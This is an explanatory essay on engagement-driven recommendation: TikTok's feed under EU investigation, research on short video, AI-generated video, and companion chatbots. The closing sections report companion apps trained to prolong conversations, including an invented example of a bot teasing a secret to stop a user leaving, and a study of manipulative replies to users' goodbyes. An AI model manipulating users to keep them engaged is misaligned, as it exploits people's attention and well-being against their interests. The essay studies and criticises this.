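TikTok's For You feed fills the phone screen with one short video at a time. Each video plays automatically, and the viewer swipes to move to the next. TikTok can measure how long a person stays on each video, so it can rank videos even for people who never like, comment or search. In November 2026 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, suggested that the company stop using viewing time to choose videos.

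### A measurement from every video

When a viewer opens one of ten thumbnails on a page, her choice reveals little about the other nine, which she may have disliked or not noticed. A full-screen feed removes that doubt because it shows only one video at a time. If she watches for half an hour, spends 15 seconds on each video and likes 3% of them, TikTok gets 120 viewing times but only three or four likes. A viewing time also gives more detail than a like because it can range from half a second to several replays.

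In a 2020 post, *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou*, the company gave finishing a longer video as an example of strong evidence of interest. Its example of weak evidence was that the viewer and the video's maker were in the same country. Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal document in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) that contained a simplified formula:

score = (chance of a like × its weight) + (chance of a comment × its weight) + (expected viewing time × its weight) + (chance of a play × its weight)

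This formula is a value function like X's, and it includes expected viewing time. The document also named retention and time spent as the measures TikTok wanted to raise. The formula is too old and too simplified to show how much weight TikTok gives viewing time today.

TikTok has a fair case for ranking videos in some way. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the company says that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, and that viewers worldwide played them more than 17 trillion times, or about 2,400 times per video on average. Nobody could look through that many videos, and asking people to rate each one would make the app tiresome to use.

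Viewing time is hard to interpret on TikTok, as on any autoplaying feed, because it can build up without the viewer making a choice. Swiping away after one second is deliberate, so it shows that a viewer didn't want a video more reliably than a long viewing time shows that she did.

### Test accounts and donated histories

Outsiders can study the feed by creating accounts and controlling which videos they watch. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds in France. Within five minutes, before the researchers had signalled any preference, TikTok showed all three accounts videos about sadness or disillusionment. The researchers then watched such videos when they appeared. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video in the three feeds was about mental health, and up to half of these were depressive. Two accounts were shown videos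 expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.

Three accounts is a very small sample, and a researcher who keeps watching sad videos behaves more consistently than most teenagers, who would also watch other kinds of video. Amnesty International and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute therefore ran further tests with automated accounts. When the accounts' viewing histories included sad videos, the share of such videos in their recommendations more than doubled. The audit is good evidence that watching videos on a subject can quickly lead TikTok to recommend more of them, but it can't show how often this happens to real users.

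Donated data are better for that purpose. European data-protection law lets people obtain their own viewing histories, which they can then give to researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations Using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) uses 9.2 million recommendations collected this way from 347 users. Average daily use in this sample rose the longer people had been on TikTok. The feed may have become better at showing these people what they valued, or they may have formed a habit. People who had tired of TikTok and left were also less likely to donate their data.

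In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere and colleagues estimated from donated histories that 30 to 50 per cent of the first thousand videos in users' feeds followed their earlier behaviour. The typical feed was much more mixed than the ones in Amnesty International's audit. Even with that average, a small group of users could have feeds that narrow sharply, and the European case concerns that group.

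### February: scrolling on autopilot

The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains the duties that probably matter here, although the Commission's press release did not name specific articles of the DSA. Every year, any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks its design creates, including foreseeable harm to physical and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. These duties apply to TikTok, which has about 170 million users in the EU, so the Commission only has to show that TikTok handled a risk badly, not that it broke a ban on any feature or video.

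The European Commission issued its first preliminary findings on design on 6 February 2026, covering TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It thought the time limits were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls took parents too much time and skill. Its suggestions included phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

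TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to challenge it.

This complaint is the Commission's closest to the concern about low-effort content, because it deals with how little effort it takes to keep watching. It applies as much to a lecture cut into one-minute pieces as to a string of pranks. But the claim that such a design weakens self-control needs evidence.

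### Attention, self-control and mood

*Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025), the largest summary of this research, pooled 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more had poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer impulse control (−0.41). They also had poorer general mental health, but this link was weaker (−0.21). The correlation with attention means that use statistically accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in attention, which is a lot for research of this kind.

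These figures don't show that the videos caused the harm. People who struggle to concentrate may prefer short videos, and poor sleep or loneliness could cause both heavy use and poor concentration. Many studies of short videos also measure "addiction" by asking people whether they have tried to cut down and failed. Anyone who answers yes is reporting a problem with self-control, so addiction scores correlate with self-control partly because the two measures overlap.

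Experiments can separate cause from effect, but most have been brief. Chiossi and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, gave 60 people a task in which they had to remember to do something later. During a break, participants used TikTok, used Twitter, watched YouTube or rested. Only those who used TikTok did worse on the task afterwards. The groups were small, and the study measured memory lapses minutes after scrolling, which are very different from a lasting loss of attention.

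In experiments for *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht found that people expected skipping between videos or within one to make them less bored, but it tended to make them more bored. This gives one reason why an evening of swiping might disappoint, since a viewer who leaves at the first dull moment doesn't watch anything long enough to become absorbed. However, the participants were mostly students and the sessions were short.

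Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that short video is harming a generation's concentration. The large studies are mostly correlational, the experiments measure effects only over minutes, and earlier generations raised similar alarms about television and comics. The students who would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok were unhappy with their situation, but their unhappiness is not evidence about their attention. A more convincing study would pay a random half of several thousand regular users to give up short video for two or three months and test everyone's attention before and after, using tasks rather than questionnaires.

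The sceptics have a stronger case against the claim that harm has been proven than against the Commission's legal position. The DSA covers foreseeable as well as actual harm, so a company can breach it by not investigating a plausible risk. The evidence is strong enough to take the risk seriously, particularly for heavy users, but not to say confidently that TikTok shortens attention spans.

### November: one tap against many seconds

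On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued separate findings about the recommender. Its statement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says this can harm people, especially vulnerable adults and minors, when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

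SCL, a society for technology law, gives a fuller account of the findings. If a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about losing weight, the system treats this as interest and supplies more. The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess this risk properly and that its safeguards don't work. Its attempts to vary the feed leave too many similar videos in place, and tapping "not interested" may not change much because the algorithm gives greater weight to viewing time. The Commission suggested four changes:

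- relying more on users' explicit preferences
- disabling viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- making the controls easier to find and use
- testing the algorithm regularly.

Viewing time can outweigh the "not interested" button even if each tap counts for far more than each view. Suppose a feed gives a user 10 points of interest in dieting videos, adds 1 point whenever she watches one to the end and subtracts 5 when she taps the button. One tap cuts her score to 5, and watching five more dieting videos to the end brings it back to 10. These numbers are invented, but they fit what officials told Martin (2026) for *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The officials said that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Clubic's *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* notes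 that TikTok also lets people reset the feed completely, but viewing counts again from then on.

Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the complaint concerns repetition. Watching hundreds of these clips in a row may harm a teenager with an eating disorder, even though a single clip is harmless to most people. Officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how far viewing time outweighs the button, or for how many users.

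TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

TikTok may hold some of the data needed to settle the matter. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had withheld its "dispersion" feature, meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. It is impossible to tell from one death whether the feature would have protected him, but comparing the control group with users who had the feature could show whether it reduces repeated exposure, which the Commission says it does not do well enough. The case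 also shows the risk of a holdout experiment on a safety measure, because the company leaves some people without protection it thinks might help them. A short test with an early stopping rule, and without minors in the control group, would reduce that risk.

Neither set of findings is a final decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Officials acknowledged to AFP that they were targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model (*EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed*, 2026).

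### A feed that ignores viewing time

Without viewing time, TikTok would have to rank videos by likes, comments, shares, follows, searches, "not interested" taps and what people say in surveys or choose in settings. The invented example below shows how the order might change. Each second of expected viewing adds 0.05 points to a video's score, a like predicted with certainty would add 5, and a "not interested" tap predicted with certainty would subtract 10.

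| Video | Expected viewing | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score with viewing time | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 20 s | 5% | 1% | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Dieting tips | 30 s | 2% | 6% | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Pottery lesson | 12 s | 8% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Political slogan | 8 s | 14% | 3% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Removing viewing time from the ranking sends the dieting video to the bottom, as the Commission would hope, and lifts the pottery lesson above the prank. It also moves the political slogan from last place to first, because supporters like it without watching for long. Facebook had a similar problem when it rewarded comments. Video makers would also respond by asking for likes in the first three seconds.

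People who rarely tap anything would lose the most personalisation. With little data about their tastes, the feed would tend to show them what pleases most people. Videos on demanding subjects with a small audience could then reach fewer people, and someone who watches every astronomy video to the end but rarely taps anything might stop getting them. If broadly popular videos are also easier to watch, the remedy for rabbit holes could increase the share of low-effort content. No public experiment on TikTok has tested this.

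The change might not end rabbit holes either. The Commission cites likes as well as viewing, and a feed can narrow through likes alone. Stated preferences help people who are watching against their own wishes, but a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for dieting videos because of her illness, and a feed that follows her explicit preferences will supply them.

It is also unclear what "disabling" viewing time would involve. TikTok could remove it from the score but still use past viewing times to predict likes. A user who lingers on dieting videos would then keep getting them if people who linger also tend to like them. Even if TikTok stopped using viewing times in its predictions, its engineers could test several versions of the feed and keep the one with the longest sessions, so viewing time would still influence what users see. A regulator who wanted to remove that influence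 would have to check the inputs, the formula and the tests used to choose between versions.

Less drastic changes might work better. A quick swipe is fairly good evidence of dislike, so TikTok could keep using short views to remove videos but give no extra credit for viewing beyond, say, five seconds. It could make "not interested" apply to a whole subject until the user reverses it, no matter how long they watch related videos. It could also limit how many videos on certain subjects appear in any hour. This would help people who don't use the controls, but someone would have to decide which lawful subjects to limit, and software might confuse a video that encourages extreme dieting with one about recovering from it.

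Surveys about individual videos could supply some of the missing information, although other platforms' tests of ranking by what users say they want were short or looked at only a few posts. TikTok could randomly assign adults to the present feed, one that ignores viewing time, or one that only caps its influence, and compare the results over several months. The useful outcomes would be how often people see more of a subject they have rejected, whether they think their time was well spent, and whether less active users get a worse feed. Comparing total viewing time would mostly show how much the change hurts TikTok's business.

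The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act, which Martin says would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Depending on how "solely" is interpreted, a platform could comply by adding a survey score with a tiny weight, which would leave the feed almost unchanged.

### Design and content in American courts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the First Amendment protects speech, including editorial choices. American plaintiffs and legislators have therefore raised the same issue by targeting the design of platforms.

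In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a negligent-design case. It awarded the young woman who had sued them $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. The case tests whether a company can be liable for features such as infinite scroll, regardless of what the videos contain. The companies can fairly object that design and content work together, since people would not keep scrolling through dull videos.

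Thousands of similar suits are going ahead. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an attempt by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to stop them, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court found it had no jurisdiction at this stage. It held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. The ruling leaves open whether the design claims will succeed.

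California's SB 976, passed in 2024, regulates the recommender directly. Rijo describes the provisions that TikTok is contesting. A platform may not give anyone under 18 a personalised "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. It must limit such feeds to an hour a day unless the parent changes the setting, and let the parent choose a feed without personalisation. The law applies regardless of what the feed contains.

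TikTok argues that the For You feed is its own editorial speech. Judge Edward Davila disagreed on 5 August and refused to block the law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. Davila called the personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He accepted that banning self-harm videos expresses a value judgement, but thought that predicting what someone will watch does not. A platform recommends cat videos because it expects the user to watch them, even if its directors have no opinion about cats.

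The distinction is useful in law, but the mirror metaphor poorly describes a feed that ranks by viewing time. Such a feed reflects what held a person's attention, which may include things they have asked not to see. The judge allowed for this by using the word "perceived". TikTok's positions also conflict somewhat, since it stresses its own editorial role in California and its users' control in Europe. However, a newspaper that lets readers choose their sections could claim both.

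The platforms' appeal asking the Ninth Circuit to block SB 976 was still pending on 6 November. By then Google, Meta and TikTok had also sued over a stricter Californian law, AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s from 1 January 2027. TikTok says the law attacks the practice of choosing what to offer according to customers' tastes, which bookshops and streaming services also do, Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*. A bookshop, however, knows what people buy but not how many seconds they spend on each page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that platforms would have to collect more data from everyone, including adults, to find out who is under 16.

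*Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 3 December California's lawyers refused to delay AB 1709 voluntarily. If the law takes effect, researchers could compare Californians just before and just after their sixteenth birthdays, who should differ little apart from the feed they get. The comparison could show whether teenagers use the apps less, sleep more or feel better without personalisation and autoplay, but not which of the two made the difference, because the law removes both.

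## AI-generated video: when content costs almost nothing to make

What people see in a feed depends on which videos creators make as well as how the feed ranks them. Creators notice which videos rank well and make more like them. AI video generators, which turn a written description into a clip, have made this much cheaper.

### One winner out of a hundred

Suppose a careful film-maker's videos hold viewers for 30 seconds on average, while AI-generated clips hold them for 15, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds across clips. A single generated clip will usually hold viewers for less time than the film-maker's videos. But if the clips' viewing times follow a bell curve, the best of 100 should hold viewers for about 35 seconds (15 + 2.5 × 8). Making those 100 clips would cost $5 at five cents each, compared with $5,000 at $50 each.

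Someone posting clips doesn't need to know which one will succeed, because the ranking system identifies it by testing them on viewers. If the system needs 500 views to evaluate each of 100 clips, people will watch 50,000 times, and most of what they see will be mediocre.

The winning clip is the one that holds attention best, which may not be the one with the most lasting value. If viewing time and value are weakly correlated across the clips, the winner will be far above average in viewing time but only slightly above average in value. If the correlation is negative, posting more variants makes the winner less valuable.

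### A contest between quality and clickbait

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier model creators who compete to have their work recommended. Each creator makes one item and chooses its level of quality, x, and its level of gaming tricks, y. Tricks such as clickbait or added moreishness raise engagement but make the item worse for the user. In a simple version of the model:

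engagement = x + y

cost to the creator = x + γy

gain to the user = α + x − y/t

Here γ is the cost of tricks relative to the cost of quality, and is always below 1. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is her gain from an item made with no effort, compared with doing something else. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement, excluding any that would give her a negative gain. Every creator pays the cost of making their item, but only the one whose item is recommended earns 1.

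When t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, tricks raise engagement as much as quality does at a tenth of the cost, so creators use tricks first. Once tricks reach y = 1, the user's gain is zero, and a creator who adds another 0.5 of tricks must also add 0.5 of quality to keep her from leaving. Beyond that point tricks and quality rise together, and the most engaging items have plenty of both.

The table shows the average result with two creators and users who are all alike.

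| What the platform recommends | Quality | Tricks | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging item | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| A random item | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The highest-quality item | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Under random recommendation, creators make no effort, but users are better off than under engagement ranking because nobody uses tricks. The paper proves that this holds whenever users are alike and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either rule. If users differ in their tolerance, either rule can be better for them. Ranking by quality does best in the table, but a real platform can't observe quality directly.

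Differences among users can also make ranking by engagement produce less engagement than ranking by quality, as happens in one case the paper gives. When there are many distinct groups of users, each creator aims at one group and can win only a small share of the audience, so creators invest little in quality.

Quality also falls when tricks take more effort. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, average quality falls from 0.52 to 0.14, because creators put more of their effort into tricks. The paper suggests that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. In the example, however, users don't benefit from the higher quality. Their gain is 0.08 when tricks are hard and 0.003 when they are easy, because easy tricks cancel out the extra quality.

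The same formulas can model AI generation if the production costs of quality and tricks are both cut to a tenth. Average video quality then rises from 0.52 to about 6, but tricks rise to about 7 and the user's gain falls even closer to zero.

The model limits each creator to one item, so it leaves out the advantage of posting a hundred variants. It also assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it, so nobody regrets watching. The empirical evidence for the model is weak. The researchers used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, with an author's anger as the measure of tricks and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The two had a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are a poor measure of quality because anger can attract them by itself.

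### Five hundred Shorts on a new account

People often call careless, mass-produced AI content "slop". For its *AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and labelled the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It counted 104 as AI-generated (21 per cent) and 165 as "brainrot" (33 per cent), which it defines as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, "often generated with AI". The data are from October 2025.

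Kapwing's definition implies that the AI and brainrot groups overlap, but it doesn't report how many videos were in both. The combined total could therefore be anywhere from 165 videos (33 per cent), if all the AI videos were also brainrot, to 269 (54 per cent), if none were. Kapwing's headline gives a range of 21 to 33 per cent instead of a total. WERSM's *1 in 5 YouTube Shorts Is Now AI Slop* added the two figures and concluded that more than half of what new users see is low-effort content, and PPC Land called the 104 AI videos "additional" to the 165. Kapwing also describes the 104 videos as "AI-generated" in one place and as slop in another, so the count may include some that people made with care.

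Kapwing also looked at the top 100 trending channels in each country. According to The Daily Dot, 278 of these 15,000 channels, or less than 2 per cent, were AI slop, and together they had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) describes the 278 as channels that posted only AI-generated videos.

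The most-viewed channel on Kapwing's list, Bandar Apna Dost, posted over 500 videos of a realistic monkey in human situations, many of them variations on the same set-up. Together the videos had 2.07 billion views, or about 4 million each. This fits a strategy of posting many variants, but the runner-up, Three Minutes Wisdom, reached 2.02 billion views with only 140 videos, typically of cute pets defeating wild animals. The list contains only successful channels, so it can't show how many people tried the same thing and failed.

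Kapwing estimated these channels' income from their views and an average advertising rate, not from actual payments. The estimates still help explain why people make such videos. The Decoder, citing the journalist Max Read, reports that most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Nigeria and Vietnam, where a successful channel can earn more than the median wage.

The feed test has serious limits. It used one account, and Kapwing chose the labels. A feed also reacts to how long the viewer stays on each video, so one early pause could affect hundreds of later recommendations. The margin of error on the 21 per cent is about 3.6 points either way only if the 500 Shorts were independent draws. Kapwing also sells video-making tools, and a striking number brings it publicity.

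Even a perfect count of AI videos in the feed would not show that YouTube's ranking favours them. A 21 per cent share of the feed would mean that the ranking promoted AI videos if they made up 10 per cent of new Shorts, but demoted them if they made up 40 per cent. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can tell which is true. A better test would use hundreds of accounts in several countries, have independent raters label the videos without knowing the purpose of the study, and compare the results with a random sample of uploads.

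### Sora and Vibes

In September 2025 two companies launched feeds entirely of AI-generated video. OpenAI's app, Sora, let people create clips from written prompts, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through other people's clips. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract elsewhere.

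In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, admitted that an app like Sora could become addictive and end up as an "RL-optimized slop feed". RL is reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for results. He promised to optimise for long-term satisfaction and set an unusually specific test. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the app.

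This question comes close to measuring lasting value, but the answer depends on who is asked. Suppose 1,000 people join Sora, 700 leave disappointed and 200 of the remaining 300 are glad they stayed. Sora would pass if only current users were asked, because 67 per cent of them are glad, but it would fail badly among everyone who tried it, because only 20 per cent are. Altman also said that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it.

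In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI said that Sora's ranking favoured creativity and active participation, "not passive scrolling", and that users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for. The signals could include views, likes, comments, requests to see less of something, and remixes, in which a user makes a new version of someone else's clip. OpenAI excluded low-quality clips whose main purpose was engagement bait. It published no weights for the signals, so outsiders couldn't tell how much a remix counted compared with a view.

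In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, members of the Sora team said that nearly all users created something on their first day and 70 per cent did so when they returned. These figures suggest that people used Sora less passively than most feeds, but they don't show how many people returned or how long they scrolled after making a clip. Making a clip may also take only one typed sentence. OpenAI had a commercial reason to encourage people to make clips, since it sold credits for making more videos on Sora.

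iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures that Sora's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February. Users spent about $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, just under six months after the launch, and the app shut down on 26 April.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed Sora's closure on a shortage of computing power, not the six-month test. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* argues that weak demand was probably decisive, since OpenAI was unlikely to close a fast-growing app. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees were surprised by how much the company had spent on Sora given the apparent lack of demand. Both explanations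 are probably true, because a company short of computing power will cut its less popular products first.

The underlying model may be reused for film-making. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to give a start-up access to it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). The talks did not concern reviving the feed.

Meta's Vibes began as a feed inside the Meta AI app. Meta described it as a way to create, discover and share AI videos with friends, but gave little indication there of how it ranks them. In February 2026 the company cited "strong early traction" and began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. Meta also said that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. But Vibes was only a few months old then, so the comparison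 was with a period before people had an easy way to make such videos.

*Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Meta gave no usage figures for Vibes but said many people sent their clips directly to friends. Meta also planned to test a subscription that would let people make more clips. If people mainly use Vibes to send clips to friends, it may be more a tool for making personal messages than a competitor to TikTok.

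### YouTube withdraws the advertising money

YouTube allows AI-generated videos but has restricted which ones can earn money. Under rules that took effect on 16 July 2026, described in International Business Times' *YouTube Cracks Down on Mass-Produced AI Content*, it no longer pays advertising income for:

- mass-produced videos that differ little from one another
- videos that aim to shock or upset people for views, such as staged rescues, whether or not AI made them
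- AI-generated presenters who give financial, medical or legal advice.

YouTube's rules cut off advertising income for channels that upload large numbers of these videos, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026). Webtekno's *YouTube, Yapay Zekâ ile Üretilen Birçok Video Türünün Para Kazanmasını Durduruyor* explains that the videos can stay on the site. YouTube typically warns a channel first and can eventually exclude it from advertising income permanently.

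Taking away advertising money should discourage expensive productions more than cheap ones. Suppose a clip costs five cents to make, and earns $1 from advertising and ten cents from links to an online shop. Without the advertising, it still makes a five-cent profit. Three Minutes Wisdom appears to have had such a link, to South Korea's largest online retailer.

YouTube has also removed channels outright. In January 2026, Geo News' *In fresh crackdown on 'AI brainrot' content* (2026) reported a follow-up by Kapwing, which found that at least 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Together, those channels had 4.7 billion views and over 35 million subscribers. YouTube therefore acted against some large channels, but viewers may not see fewer such videos, because new channels can quickly replace the old ones. The removals also came before the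 July rules, so they are not evidence of the rules' effect. Repeating the feed test with many accounts would be more informative.

Enforcement can hurt people who make their own videos. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from creators who never show their faces and say the crackdown penalises them too. Even a good detector is likely to make some mistakes. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of 1,000 slop channels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of 20,000 honest ones. It will flag 950 slop channels and 1,000 honest ones, so just over half of the flagged channels will be honest.

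YouTube was also testing viewer surveys to identify slop. Surveys could reduce such mistakes, but viewers may reject a useful video because it looks artificial. They may also not notice that a video they enjoyed was one of a thousand near-copies.

### Do viewers want these videos?

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, compares generative AI to the synthesiser in music. Kapwing quotes him as saying that a video is no better or worse because 75 per cent of it is AI-generated rather than 5 per cent. He is right that the cost of making a video doesn't determine its value. Cheap production could be especially useful for subjects with small audiences. An animated history of one village might interest only 200 people, which is too few to justify paying an animator but enough to justify spending $5.

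Some companies want to make videos for a single viewer. PYMNTS describes Kaon AI, a start-up that generates video in real time around a viewer's interests instead of choosing from existing videos. This could give viewers videos that no film-maker would find profitable to make. But if such a service judged its videos by how long people watched, it could also search for whatever each viewer found hardest to stop watching, without waiting for a person to make it.

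The billions of views that defenders can also cite are weak evidence that people choose these videos, because the feed plays them automatically. YouTube also showed AI videos to Kapwing's new account without any sign that the user liked them. Downloads of Sora, whose feed was made only of generated clips, fell once the novelty had passed, which is some evidence that people don't want such videos. But OpenAI had also restricted the use of celebrities and copyrighted characters, which may have made the app less fun, and people who tired of Sora might still enjoy an occasional generated clip on TikTok.

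To find out whether viewers value AI videos less in hindsight, researchers would have to ask them. General opinion polls are a poor substitute. Webtekno cites a figure that only 26 per cent of the public views AI positively, but someone who dislikes the technology may still enjoy the monkey videos. YouTube could use the star ratings it already collects to compare AI-generated and other Shorts that people watched for equally long. If the AI-generated ones got lower ratings, viewing time would overstate their value. YouTube would also need to hide the AI label from a random half of viewers, to separate their opinion of the video from their opinion of how it was made.

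## Companion apps: chatbots built to prolong conversation

A companion app writes each reply for one user just after she sends a message, so unlike a feed, which can only show what somebody has already made, it never runs out of material and can respond to what she has just revealed. Replika, Character.AI and Chai sell these conversations as friendship, romance or emotional support. Using a companion takes more activity than watching videos, because the user has to type, but it saves her social effort. A friend may be busy, disagree with her or need cheering up, while a chatbot is always available and requires nothing in return.

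Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that companies train chatbots on signals that favour undemanding companionship. A user's rating reflects how comfortable a reply feels in the moment, but not whether months of such conversation make other people seem like hard work. The same ease can also help people socially, since someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may go into the real one with more confidence. The paper, by researchers at Google, reviews earlier studies and presents no new data.

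### What Chai rewarded in 2023

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these chatbots more engaging. The company started with GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

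The company then needed to know which replies users found engaging. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the company inferred this from the conversations. It counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies and K set to 2, only the first eight count as engaging.

Chai used these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate the probability that a reply was engaging, based on the recent conversation. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

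Suppose a user writes that she should go to bed. The reward model might give "good night, sleep well" a 10 per cent chance of getting an answer, a question about her plans for tomorrow 50 per cent, and a promise to reveal a secret 70 per cent. The app would then show the promise. These numbers are invented, but the bias follows from the labels, which count the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it was a kind and well-timed good night.

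Chai also tried a different label, under which a reply passed if the user did not press the button to request another version. The company compared chatbots using reward models trained on each label, and on both together, with a chatbot that had no reward model. It followed new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
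|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations lengthened them the most but raised retention the least, so conversation length was a poor proxy even for the company's own commercial goal. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the last two may not really differ. All the changes are relative, so if 10 per cent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have kept about 13 per cent.

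Factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote also affected conversation length. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Users' star ratings were little help, because 84 per cent of rated messages got the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on length.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves. They did not measure whether users felt less lonely or were glad they had spent the time. The paper also reads like a draft, with an "X" where a few numbers should be.

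The paper describes a system from 2023, so it can't show how Chai or its competitors train their chatbots now. But outsiders can examine the messages that current apps send, and those sent at the end of a conversation are revealing.

### What the apps write when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three sets of records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell shows the company that the user wants to leave and gives the chatbot one more chance to reply.

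The researchers tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, play the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. No real user sent these goodbyes, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". Real users with months of shared history might get different replies.

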